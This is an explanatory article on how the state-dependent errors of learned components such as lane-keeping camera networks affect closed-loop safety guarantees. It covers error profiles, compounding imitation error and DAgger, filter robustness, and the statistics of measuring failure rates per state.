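# Safety guarantees when an AI component's error depends on the state it is in

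## A learned component inside a loop, and how its error varies with the state

A learned component is a model, usually a neural network, that engineers fit to data and then build into a larger system. Examples include a network that estimates a car's position in its lane from camera images, a model that reads medical scans, and a language model that writes code. Every such component makes errors, which are more frequent or larger in some situations than in others. Researchers working on safety guarantees study what they can prove about the whole system, such as that the car stays in its lane, from what they know about the component's errors. Most of their methods come from control theory, which studies how to steer a system using measurements, and from formal verification, which uses a mathematical model of a system to prove its properties.

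A safety proof can start by describing the learned component's error as a function of the state. A single accuracy figure is a poor starting point because an average doesn't show in which states the errors occur.

### The loop

Take a car that follows a road made of straights and corners. A camera photographs the road ahead, a network turns each picture into an estimate of the car's distance from the lane centre, and a controller turns the estimate into a steering angle. The estimates are accurate on straights and poor near corners. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, write this kind of arrangement as three equations, building on a model from Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*:

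$$x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), \qquad y(k) = g(x(k)) + v(k), \qquad u(k) = h(y(k))$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| $x(k)$ | the state at time step $k$: the facts about the system and its surroundings on which its behaviour depends | place on the road, distance from the lane centre, heading, speed |
| $u(k)$ | the action | steering angle |
| $f$ | the dynamics: the rule that gives the next state from the present state and action | equations of motion |
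| $g(x(k))$ | the true value of whatever the component estimates | true distance from the lane centre |
| $v(k)$ | the component's error | estimated minus true distance |
| $y(k)$ | the component's output | estimated distance |
| $h$ | the controller: the rule that turns outputs into actions | steering rule |

The component need not estimate the whole state. In the lane-keeping system of *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), the state is the car's two map coordinates and its heading, but the camera component outputs only the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading relative to the lane.

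The model is useful because its equations leave out the pictures. Nobody has a tractable formula for how a road turns into pixels and pixels into an estimate. The model puts all the error from this process into one term, $v$, so a proof of safety needs only a bound on $v$ and a description of the car's motion. The proof holds only if that bound is correct.

The arrangement is a closed loop: the component's output influences the action, and the action influences which state comes next. Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose that each steering action shifts the car sideways by half the estimated distance, back towards the centre. If $d$ is the true distance from the centre, then

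$$d(k+1) = d(k) - 0.5\,y(k) = 0.5\,d(k) - 0.5\,v(k).$$

With errors of at most 0.1 m, a car that starts within 0.1 m of the centre stays there. With errors of up to 0.6 m, it can drift towards 0.6 m. If the error reaches 0.6 m only near a corner that lasts three steps, and is at most 0.1 m elsewhere, the car's distance from the centre can grow to 0.35 m, then 0.475 m, then at most 0.54 m before the road straightens and the car recovers. If the lane leaves 0.55 m to spare on each side, an engineer who knows where the errors occur can prove that the car stays in its lane, but knowing only the largest error on the road is not enough.

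The example is simplified in that the error depends only on the car's position along the road. In a real car, the error may also depend on $d$, because a car that has drifted sees the lane lines from an unfamiliar angle. A bad estimate that makes the car drift can then lead to a worse one.

### The error profile

An error profile is a function that gives the component's error, or a bound on it, at each state. In its simplest form it is a function $H$ such that

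$$|v(k)| \le H(x(k)).$$

Geng and colleagues divide the states into regions and give each region its own constant error bound. They expect the error to vary because pictures blur at high speed and the beams of a LiDAR (a laser range sensor) reflect badly at some angles. They generated 4,000 runs of a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a single turn with LiDAR instead of a camera, and most of the error occurred near the corner. Dean and colleagues instead use an error profile that rises with the distance between the current state and the nearest state in the training data.

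Either kind of profile is limited by its list of relevant facts. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, add lighting, rain and fog to the car's position and speed, and rely on experts to name the factors that matter. A relevant factor is easy to miss. *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset of lane-keeping systems in production cars, shows different deviations from the lane centre at the same curvature, depending on whether the car is entering or leaving the curve. A profile that listed only curvature would not distinguish the two cases.

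The profile is also hard to use at run time, because it is a function of the true state and the car has only the estimate. Miao and colleagues start from a "perception contract", which lists, for each true state, the outputs that the component may produce there. They then use the contract to find every state that could have produced a given output. If the camera puts the car 0.1 m left of centre and the error near this corner can reach 0.6 m, the car may be anywhere from 0.7 m left to 0.5 m right. Their controller acts on the riskiest of these candidate states. The correction kept the system safe in 33 of 45 simulated driving scenarios in which the uncorrected system had become unsafe. They attribute the other 12 failures to the contract, which they had learned from data and which did not always include the component's actual output.

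### Bias, spread and reported uncertainty

Either bias or spread can make $H$ large near a corner. Bias is the average error at a given state. For example, the network may place the car 0.3 m too far to the right in picture after picture. Spread is how much the errors vary around that average. Statisticians call errors heteroscedastic when their spread differs from state to state. Geng and colleagues use the word more loosely, for absolute errors, which combine bias and spread. A bound has to cover both, but the remedies differ. Averaging ten successive estimates leaves the bias unchanged but reduces the spread by a factor of about three if the errors are independent, which errors on near-identical pictures often are not.

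Many components also output an estimate of their own uncertainty, such as "0.4 m left of centre, give or take 0.05 m". This estimate also comes from a learned model, so it can be wrong too. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show an image classifier that wrongly labelled one picture "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and another "stone wall" with 88%. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain that a model can be confident and wrong because its uncertainty is the loss it would expect if its own predictions were right. Only outside data can show how well those predictions match the world.

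Researchers usually classify uncertainty by whether more information would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but looking the word up would resolve only the second. For the car, low sun that washes out the lane line causes aleatoric uncertainty, while having too few corners in the training data causes epistemic uncertainty.

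Whether error is reducible depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly when a second is added. Similarly, a car with one camera cannot reduce its error from glare, but its designer can by adding a LiDAR. The model with the extra input then needs more data, so some of the irreducible error becomes error that more data can reduce.

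Components that report the two kinds of uncertainty separately often get the division wrong. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) tests this on an artificial problem where the true curve and noise level are known. Where the input $x$ was below 0.4, the data had almost no noise but followed a rapidly oscillating curve that is hard to learn. Above 0.4, the curve was easy to learn and the noise was large. The test used an ensemble, which is several copies of a network trained from different random starting points. Each copy output a prediction and a noise level, and disagreement among the copies measured epistemic uncertainty. Below 0.4, the predictions were wrong, and the ensemble reported high noise and low epistemic uncertainty when the noise was actually low and the epistemic uncertainty high.

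A network learns its noise level from the squared gaps between its predictions and the data, and the average squared gap is the noise variance plus the square of the bias. With a true scatter of 0.05 m and a bias of 0.3 m, the learned variance is 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925, which looks like a scatter of 0.30 m. The copies of the network share the same data and much the same bias, so they agree. This mix-up may do little harm to a controller that only needs the total size of the error, since the total is still large. But it misleads the designer into concluding that more corner pictures would not help. The total also comes out large only in states with training data, because elsewhere the network had no gaps to learn from. Jiménez and colleagues advise engineers to check bias separately on held-out data and to treat reported epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound.

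### Three kinds of assurance

A proof about the three equations applies directly only to the model they describe. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, state the link to the real machine as an implication: if the model has the property and the assumptions hold for this machine in this environment, then the machine has the property. If an assumption fails, the theorem is still true of the model, but it no longer guarantees that the car will stay on the road. The assumptions required depend on the kind of assurance offered.

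A worst-case guarantee is a proof that the system never leaves its safe set (the states within which the controller must keep it), for any errors within the profile. The proof needs an error bound that holds at every state the system can encounter, and a finite number of test drives cannot establish one without further assumptions. Dean and colleagues assume the error is smooth, meaning that near a training state it changes by at most $S$ for each unit of distance. If the camera was 0.05 m off at a training position and $S$ is 0.2, then half a metre away the error is at most 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.15 m. They estimate $S$ by sampling densely around the training states, and that estimate requires another smoothness assumption.

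Some guarantees come with a stated probability instead. Geng and colleagues derive their regional error bounds from recorded errors by conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning past errors into bounds on future ones. From these bounds and the system's starting state, they compute the reachable sets, which contain every state the system could be in at each moment. The racing car stays inside these sets for a whole run with a probability of at least 95%. The guarantee is probabilistic only because the error bounds are; the reachable sets are computed from those bounds by ordinary worst-case reasoning. Up to one run in twenty may break the bounds, and the guarantee does not cover those runs. In 2,000 new test runs of the car, the bounds that gave the smallest reachable sets held for the whole run 97.5% of the time.

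This kind of guarantee allows exceptions to its bound, but it assumes that new runs use the same controller as the recorded ones and have starting points and errors from the same distribution. Dean and colleagues point out that this assumption fails easily. An engineer who collects data with one controller and uses the data to build another changes which states the system visits. A change of town or season can also break the assumption, so *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) pairs the safety proof with a check of the model in the environment where the system will operate.

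Measurements of past driving don't guarantee how a car will behave in future, but they can show how its error varies with the state. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025) analyses the OpenLKA data, which covers more than 280 hours of driving in over 60 car models. On nearly straight roads with clear markings, the cars stayed within 0.2 m of the lane centre. In curves, they drifted outwards by about 8 cm for every 0.01 per metre of curvature (one divided by the radius of the bend). This is the running example on real roads, with two complications. First, the drift comes from the whole system, not just the camera. One car ran 1.2 m wide in a sharp bend, which Wang and colleagues attribute to limits on its steering rather than to its camera. Second, they measured lane position with another learned camera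 model, which may have had trouble with the same bends.

Such a record needs little more than sound measurement to describe the past. Using it to predict requires the further assumption that the future will resemble the past, and extending a trend to rarer states requires stronger assumptions. The fitted line gives a drift of about 0.4 m at a curvature of 0.05 per metre, a bend with a radius of 20 m, but *OpenLKA* reports deviations of almost 1.5 m on sharper bends.

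Papers often present both a theorem and experimental results. *VISION-SLS* (2026), a method for control from camera images, stayed safe in 100% of trials on a small-car benchmark, compared with a reported 93% for an earlier method. These trials are evidence about one benchmark. The method also has a worst-case guarantee, provided its state-dependent error bound is valid. Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers on guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems and found that assumptions about sensing and perception were frequently underspecified, so readers often have to work out for themselves what such a bound requires.

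### Patients and conversations

For a diagnostic model, the state includes the patient's condition and history, the scanner and the hospital. The model is also part of a loop, because a diagnosis leads to a treatment that changes the patient, but no one can write down $f$ as they can for a car. Collecting data for each region of the profile is also harder. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting of researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, warns that each new patient might be out of distribution, meaning unlike the patients in the training data. Yet Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that a patient wants to know how reliable the test is for her, not on average.

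For a language model, the closest thing to a state is the task and its context, meaning the instructions, the conversation so far and any files or tools the model can use. Part of the dynamics is known exactly, because each output is added to the model's next input, but no equation of motion gives the rest, such as a user's next reply. There is also no agreed measure of distance between tasks, which a bound on how fast the error changes with distance would require. The safe set is also vaguer than it is for a car, whose lane has measurable edges. The workshop report calls safety "less well-defined" for chatbots and clinical advice than for robots.

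## Why average accuracy does not determine safety

Average accuracy predicts how much harm a system will do only under conditions that closed-loop systems rarely meet. When those conditions hold, it is a better tool than an error profile because it is easier to measure, requiring only a test set and a simple calculation.

### Visits, errors and costs

Suppose that a component does harm only through its errors, and that the harms of separate errors add up. Let $p(x)$ be the share of its decisions that the deployed system makes in state $x$, $e(x)$ the component's error rate there, and $c(x)$ the average cost of an error there, including its later consequences. Then

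$$\text{expected harm per decision} = \sum_x p(x)\,e(x)\,c(x).$$

A test measures a different sum. If $q(x)$ is the share of test cases in state $x$, the average error is

$$\bar e = \sum_x q(x)\,e(x).$$

This average ignores how harmful each error is, and it weights states by their frequency in the test set instead of on the road. It determines the total harm for every possible error profile only if $p(x)c(x)$ is the same multiple of $q(x)$ in every state. If the multiple differs between two states, moving errors from one to the other can leave the average unchanged while the total harm rises or falls. In practice, anyone who infers safety from accuracy assumes that the deployed system encounters each state as often as it appears in the test set and that all errors are equally harmful.

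Two hypothetical components both have an average error rate of 5% on a test set of 90% straights and 10% corners. Component A errs 5% of the time everywhere. Component B errs 1% of the time on straights and 41% of the time at corners, which averages to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%.

| Average error rate | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| On the test set | 5% | 5% |
| On a route that is half corners | 5% | 21% |
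| When a reliable fallback handles every corner | 5% | 1% |

On the winding route, B errs four times as often as A. If a fallback such as a human driver handles the corners, the component works only on straights, where B errs a fifth as often as A. B makes fewer errors than A wherever corners make up less than 10% of decisions, but an engineer who knows only the two averages cannot work this out or judge whether the fallback is worth using. The severity of errors also matters. If an error at a corner does ten times as much harm as one on a straight, then even on the test set's mix, A does 9.5 units of harm per 100 decisions and B does 41.9.

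Real driving models show such a gap. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested end-to-end models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path, in three simulators built from recordings of real roads. In one simulator, four models passed 87–91% of straight stretches but only 33–56% of turns of the same length. In another, two models both scored 0.46 overall, but one passed 51% of the turns and the other 68%. Turning ability hardly affected the score because the score mostly measures how a car reacts to scripted traffic, and only 10–16% of the failed drives ended at a turn.

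Even the choice of unit affects how much each situation counts toward an average. *VLADriveBench* (2026), a test of whether driving models act in line with their stated reasoning, takes ten readings a second. A ten-second stop at a red light gives 100 readings and two seconds of cruising give 20, so an average over readings would mostly reflect waiting. The benchmark averages over metres of road instead. This may represent the road more evenly, but neither unit gives extra weight to dangerous places.

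### The loop changes the visited states

In the two-component example, $p(x)$ depended only on the route. In a closed loop it also depends on the component's own errors.

The steering rule from the lane-keeping example, $d(k+1) = d(k) - 0.5\,y(k)$, shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a network makes no error at the lane centre but errs more the further the car drifts, with $v = -1.2\,d$. Its output is then $y = d + v = -0.2\,d$, which puts the car on the wrong side of the centre, and

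$$d(k+1) = d(k) + 0.1\,d(k) = 1.1\,d(k).$$

This network's error never exceeds 1.2 cm on pictures from a very steady human driver, who stays within 1 cm of the centre. But when the network steers the car itself from 1 cm off centre, the drift grows by 10% a step and exceeds the 0.55 m of spare lane in 43 steps, so the car leaves the road. The earlier example's network, with errors of up to 10 cm everywhere, does far worse on the human's pictures but keeps the car within 10 cm of the centre.

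An open-loop test runs a driving network on recorded driving, so its output does not affect the car. In a closed-loop test, the output steers the car. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) compares two versions of a driving network. The version with the smaller open-loop error on 10,000 test examples drove far worse in closed-loop tests. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla and colleagues, 2018) describes two models with similar open-loop errors. One crashed in every trial, while the other completed most of them. The model that crashed had made one large steering error in a turn, which is hard to detect in an average.

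Gao and colleagues tested how one model's error depended on the states it visited. They started the model from positions that a human driver had recorded inside junctions, and checked where it planned to be two seconds later. The planned position fell outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2–3% of frames. When the model planned from positions it had reached by its own driving, the figure was 12%. Small heading errors were a major cause of failure. Turning the car by 4° at the entry to a junction, towards each model's vulnerable side, made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Shifting the car sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect.

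### Compounding error and DAgger

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get when a model (the imitator) learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. Let $\epsilon$ be the imitator's average error rate per step in the states that the expert visits, let a run last $T$ steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, then

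$$J(\text{imitator}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon.$$

Until its first mistake, the imitator is in states that the expert visits, so the chance that it makes a mistake during the run is at most $T\epsilon$. After a mistake, it may be in states that appear in no recording, where in the worst case every remaining step incurs a loss of 1. At most $T$ steps remain, so multiplying the two bounds gives $T^2\epsilon$.

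With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows 10 units of extra cost. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the bound would be 0.1. Doubling the run to 200 steps raises it to 40. At 1,000 steps the bound is useless, because it allows an extra cost of 1,000 and a run of that length can't cost more than that.

Some problems behave this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which each output of a model becomes its next input. If the model errs 0.1% of the time when its previous output was correct, the paper's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps, not the 0.1 obtained by multiplying the error rate by the number of steps.

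Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects training data in the states that the imitator itself reaches:

1. The expert drives, and the imitator trains on the recording.
2. The imitator drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
3. The engineers add these labelled states to the data, retrain the imitator on everything so far, and go back to step 2.

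After enough rounds, at least one of the trained imitators satisfies

$$J(\text{imitator}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + \text{a constant}.$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single imitator could achieve on the states gathered over all $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof replaces the imitator with the expert one step at a time and adds up the changes in cost. This gives the same three-factor sum as before, which combines the states the imitator visits, how often it errs in them, and how much each error adds to the total cost.

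With $u = 3$, 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the term that grows with $T$ is 0.3. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the term grows in proportion to $T$. If one mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic again. DAgger also needs an expert who can say what to do in states they would never have got into, and the imitator has to drive while it still drives badly.

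Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game whose track floats in space. A controller trained only on an expert's laps kept falling off no matter how many laps they added, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed a recovery. With DAgger and one new lap per round, after 15 rounds the controller never fell off.

Gao and colleagues recently applied DAgger to the lane-keeping model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In the simulator where they trained it, the model passed 19% of turns at first, 51% after training on human drives and 76% after the DAgger stage. Leaving out the samples from the model's own states lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points across the three simulators. They also pushed the car off its line on purpose and labelled the way back. The model learned to undo the pushes, but it drove turns by itself no better than a copy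 trained for equally long without the new data. Apparently, the training data has to include the states that the system gets itself into, not just unusual ones.

### When errors compound less, and when they compound more

The quadratic bound is a worst case for a given error rate per step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gets a better bound by counting runs instead of steps. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the imitator and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. They follow the same path until their first disagreement, so $\rho$ is the same whichever one is in control. The imitator's loss is therefore at most $\rho R$, where $R$ is the largest total reward possible in a run, with no extra term for the shift in visited states.

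They then show that $\rho$ need not grow with the length of the run. Suppose that the imitator trains on $n$ recorded runs with the log loss, a penalty of $\log(1/\text{probability})$ for the probability it gave to each of the expert's actions. Suppose also that the expert is deterministic and is one of the $|\Pi|$ policies that the imitator could learn. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

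$$\text{loss in total reward} \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

For 1,000 possible policies, 1,000 runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the imitator loses at most 8.5% of $R$, regardless of how many steps a run lasts. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then $R = T$ and this bound grows linearly with $T$ rather than quadratically.

Quadratic growth returns if the imitator has to learn a separate policy for each step, although most networks use the same parameters at every step. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of runs needed can grow with $T^2$, even when the imitator can query the expert as in DAgger. In experiments, imitators of a simulated walking figure and of an Atari player did about as well, relative to the expert, on long runs as on short ones. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, imitators did worse as the strings got longer, which Foster and colleagues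 attribute to the more complex expert that longer strings require. Each imitator had the same network architecture as its expert, so it could represent the expert's policy, which nobody can ensure for a camera network that copies a human driver.

When the imitator cannot represent the expert's policy, its errors can again grow with the length of the task. For models that generate text piece by piece, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) gives worst-case results suggesting that an efficient training method probably cannot avoid this growth. These results are relevant to language-model agents on long tasks. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that querying the expert in the imitator's own states is particularly useful when the imitator cannot represent the expert's policy. With such queries, the imitator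 only has to represent how good each action is, which can be much simpler than the expert's full behaviour. In their simulations, a method built on this idea had the largest advantage when the imitator's network was much smaller than the expert's.

A steering angle is continuous, so an imitator will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. The two then disagree somewhere in nearly every run, $\rho$ is close to 1, and the argument from whole runs gives no useful guarantee. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two systems that the imitator can't tell apart using the recordings. If it copies the expert closely, it destabilises one of them, and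 small errors multiply as in the example with the factor of 1.1.

Their result covers only imitators that respond smoothly to the current state alone, with at most a fixed amount of randomness. It doesn't apply if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path, and it need not apply to imitators that commit to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that committing to several actions prevents exponential growth if the system is stable without any control. For other systems, it proves that adding noise to the expert's actions during recording helps, because the expert then demonstrates recoveries. A car is one of these other systems, since it doesn't drift back to the lane centre by itself. DAgger is therefore not the only remedy, and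 with noisy recordings the expert doesn't have to come back to label new states.

### The most accurate estimator can be less robust

Average error can also mislead in the design of the estimator itself. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, study filters, which combine a prediction from the system's dynamics with a new measurement, such as a camera network's position estimate. For a single quantity, a simple case of their model is

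$$\text{estimate} = \text{prediction} + K\,(\text{measurement} - \text{prediction}),$$

where the gain $K$ sets how far to trust the measurement. If the prediction's error has variance 1 and the measurement's error has variance $r$, and the two are independent, then

$$\text{mean squared error} = (1-K)^2 + K^2 r.$$

When $r$ rises by one unit, the mean squared error rises by $K^2$, so $K^2$ measures the filter's sensitivity to unexpected noise.

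Suppose that $r = 1$ in the clear weather of the training data. The mean squared error is lowest at $K = 0.5$, where it equals 0.50. Lowering $K$ slightly from there barely increases the error but reduces the sensitivity $K^2$ much more. With $K = 0.3$, the error in clear weather is a little higher, at 0.58. But if rain raises $r$ to 5, the error is 0.94 with $K = 0.3$ and 1.50 with $K = 0.5$.

The general proof does the same with matrices. Al Makdah and colleagues look for the least sensitive filter whose mean squared error stays below a chosen limit. Any change to that filter's gain that lowers the error raises the sensitivity, so tightening the limit always makes the filter more sensitive. The Kalman filter, the standard filter with the least mean squared error, is at one end of this trade-off and is the most sensitive. For a stable system, the filter at the other end ignores its measurements,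 so noise in them cannot affect it.

The theorem is about linear filters and the amount of noise, so it doesn't show that a more accurate neural network is always more fragile. The evidence for the closed loop is numerical. A simulated vehicle followed its path more closely with the Kalman filter when the noise was as expected, but a more cautious filter did better when the noise variance was 25 times larger. Al Makdah and colleagues also compared six filters on camera errors from a driving simulator in clear and rainy weather. The filter that was most accurate in clear weather had the largest proportional increase in error in rain.

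The trade-off also depends on using the same gain in all weather. An engineer who knows that $r$ is 5 in rain can switch to $K = 1/6$ when it rains, which reduces the error to 0.83, lower than with either fixed gain. An error profile that includes the weather would provide this value of $r$.

### When a single figure is enough

Error rates for each state don't always rank components. The error profiles of components A and B cross, so a buyer needs more than the profiles to choose between them. Splitting a test set by state also makes the estimates less precise, because each rests on fewer cases. At an error rate of 5%, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points for all 1,000 test pictures but 2.2 for the 100 pictures of corners. Gao and colleagues had this problem with their 99 turns in one simulator, where they could statistically distinguish the models in only 4 of 21 pairs.

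A long list of figures also makes selective reporting easier. If a developer compares two equally good components on 20 independent manoeuvres at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one spurious difference is 64%. Agreeing on a single figure in advance stops developers from choosing which figure to report, though they can still choose the benchmark. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, five models had a "home" benchmark, which their developers had used for training or reported results on. These models passed an average of 64% of turns on their home benchmark and 36% on the other two.

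Some single-number measures of error predict driving performance much better than others. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) reports that Codevilla and colleagues found, across 45 models, a correlation of only 0.39 between mean squared error and closed-loop success, while mean absolute error and two other measures exceeded 0.6. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results of newer models and found that the average distance between planned and recorded paths did not predict closed-loop scores. A composite open-loop score did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, higher than that of any of its parts. This score can fall to zero if the planned path causes a collision or leaves the road, so it partly accounts for the consequences of errors.

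That result comes from eight models, and it concerns how well one overall score predicts another. The models that Gao and colleagues tested differed by only about three points on a later version of the same composite score, yet their closed-loop pass rates on turns ranged from 9% to 68%. A composite score can rank models roughly correctly and still hide a weakness they share. Gao and colleagues recommend publishing the success rate for each manoeuvre alongside the overall score, so that models can still be compared on an agreed figure and readers can see where the failures are.

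An average is enough in a few situations. One is tracking successive versions of the same design. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite work at Waymo, a robotaxi company, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve as models in a single family grew, though the relationship did not hold between families. Another is a component outside any feedback loop, such as a model that reads postcodes on envelopes. Its mistakes don't affect which envelope comes next, so a random sample of the post includes each kind of envelope in the right proportion. The average error on that sample is then enough, provided that all misreadings are about equally serious.

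An average also works if it measures harm directly in the closed loop, as a crash rate does when crashes are about equally serious. To estimate a crash rate in simulation, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) adjusts how often simulated drivers make each kind of mistake until the types of crash occur about as often as in real statistics. A crash rate already accounts for how often the system enters each state, what errors it makes there and how much harm those errors cause, but only for one system in one mix of states. It has to be measured again if the car moves to a town with more corners, just as a chest X-ray model needs new tests at a new hospital.

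## Measuring an error profile

Engineers usually have to measure an error profile with a limited number of tests. Some methods estimate the error everywhere, while others search for the states where it is worst.

### Cells and the 3/n rule

The simplest profile is a table of failure rates. The engineer divides the states into cells, such as gentle curves on a dry road at 50–60 km/h, decides what counts as a failure (say, an estimate more than 0.3 m off), and measures how often the component fails in each cell. The table can't show variation within a cell, so a cell that includes both fresh and worn lane markings gets a single rate for both.

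A cell with no failures may still have a failure rate above zero. If the rate is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

By this rule, 10,000 trials without a failure bound the overall failure rate at 0.03%. If the engineer splits them into 100 equal cells, each cell has 100 trials and a bound of only 3%. The two bounds are consistent, because a component that fails 3% of the time in one cell and never in the other 99 has an overall failure rate of 0.03%. Bounding every cell at 0.03% would take a million trials. Each 3% bound also has a 5% chance of being wrong, so for 95% confidence that all 100 hold, each bound has to rise to about 7%.

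The rule also requires independent trials, so 10,000 near-identical frames from one drive are worth far fewer than 10,000 trials.

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of variables. With five levels per variable and 10,000 clean trials spread evenly, the bounds are:

| Variables | Cells | Trials per cell | 95% upper bound per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 400 | 0.75% |
| 3 | 125 | 80 | 3.7% |
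| 4 | 625 | 16 | 17% |
| 6 | 15,625 | fewer than 1 | none for many cells |

Real data are spread unevenly, which makes error harder to measure in small groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It contains 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only six of those 620 are Hispanic. Of the 32 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, eight have fewer than ten patients.

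### Borrowing data from similar states

A table treats neighbouring cells as unrelated, although a bend with a radius of 210 m is much like one with a radius of 200 m. Suppose 100 cells are ordered by curvature, and the failure rate changes by at most 0.2 percentage points from one cell to the next. A cell and its four neighbours on each side have 900 clean trials in total, which bounds their average failure rate at 0.33%. The middle cell can exceed that average by at most 0.44 points, so its bound is about 0.8% instead of 3%. The improvement depends entirely on the figure of 0.2, which the engineer has to justify separately. Dean and colleagues rely on a similar assumption when they bound the error around each training state.

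When the cells have no natural order, as with ethnicity or type of scanner, regression can pool the data. Herlihy and colleagues model a group's performance as a baseline plus a contribution from each attribute, with corrections for particular combinations. A penalty keeps the corrections small unless the data clearly support them. For six variables with five levels each, the baseline and attribute contributions require 25 numbers, compared with 15,625 for a full table. In their tests, this was much more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for small groups.

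The penalty can also hide a real effect. If rain and darkness are each harmless but together blind the camera, and the test included only six wet nights, the regression will probably underestimate the failure rate on wet nights.

A Gaussian process does the same for continuous states. This regression method assumes that nearby states have similar errors, and it outputs an expected error and a spread for every state. The spread widens away from the data. The standard version assumes equally noisy errors everywhere, so Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, used a version with input-dependent noise for a simulated lane-keeping car:

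1. Collect pairs of true and estimated states, and subtract one from the other to get the errors.
2. Fit an ordinary Gaussian process to the errors.
3. Fit a second Gaussian process to the gaps between the errors and the first fit, which gives a noise level for each state.
4. Use these noise levels to recompute the expected error and its spread.

The method outputs a region around each camera estimate that should contain the true state with 95% probability. Because the method starts from the estimate, the car can use it while driving, but could not directly use a profile defined on the true state.

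Sun and colleagues also used the results of controller training to choose where to collect more data. They trained a controller to keep the car in its lane from anywhere in the region, found the estimates for which training had failed, and sampled more states around those. A rough estimate is good enough far from the lane edge, so the extra samples went where accuracy mattered. They tested the controllers from starting points where an unsteered car would leave its lane within a second. When the controller treated the camera estimates as exact, the car left the lane in 61% of ten-second runs. Both even and targeted sampling produced much safer controllers, and targeted sampling needed fewer samples.

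The 95% coverage applies to a single state, not to a whole drive. If 100 successive estimates were independent, all 100 regions would contain the true state in only 0.6% of drives. A Gaussian process can also miss a narrow peak in the error, such as one at the mouth of a tunnel, if no sample falls within the peak.

### Networks that predict their own spread

A Gaussian process becomes slow with large datasets and is hard to apply directly to images. A common alternative is a network with two outputs for each input $x$, a prediction $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. Engineers train it by minimising the average of

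$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)},$$

where $y$ is the true value. A large variance reduces the second term but increases the first. For a fixed prediction, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error.

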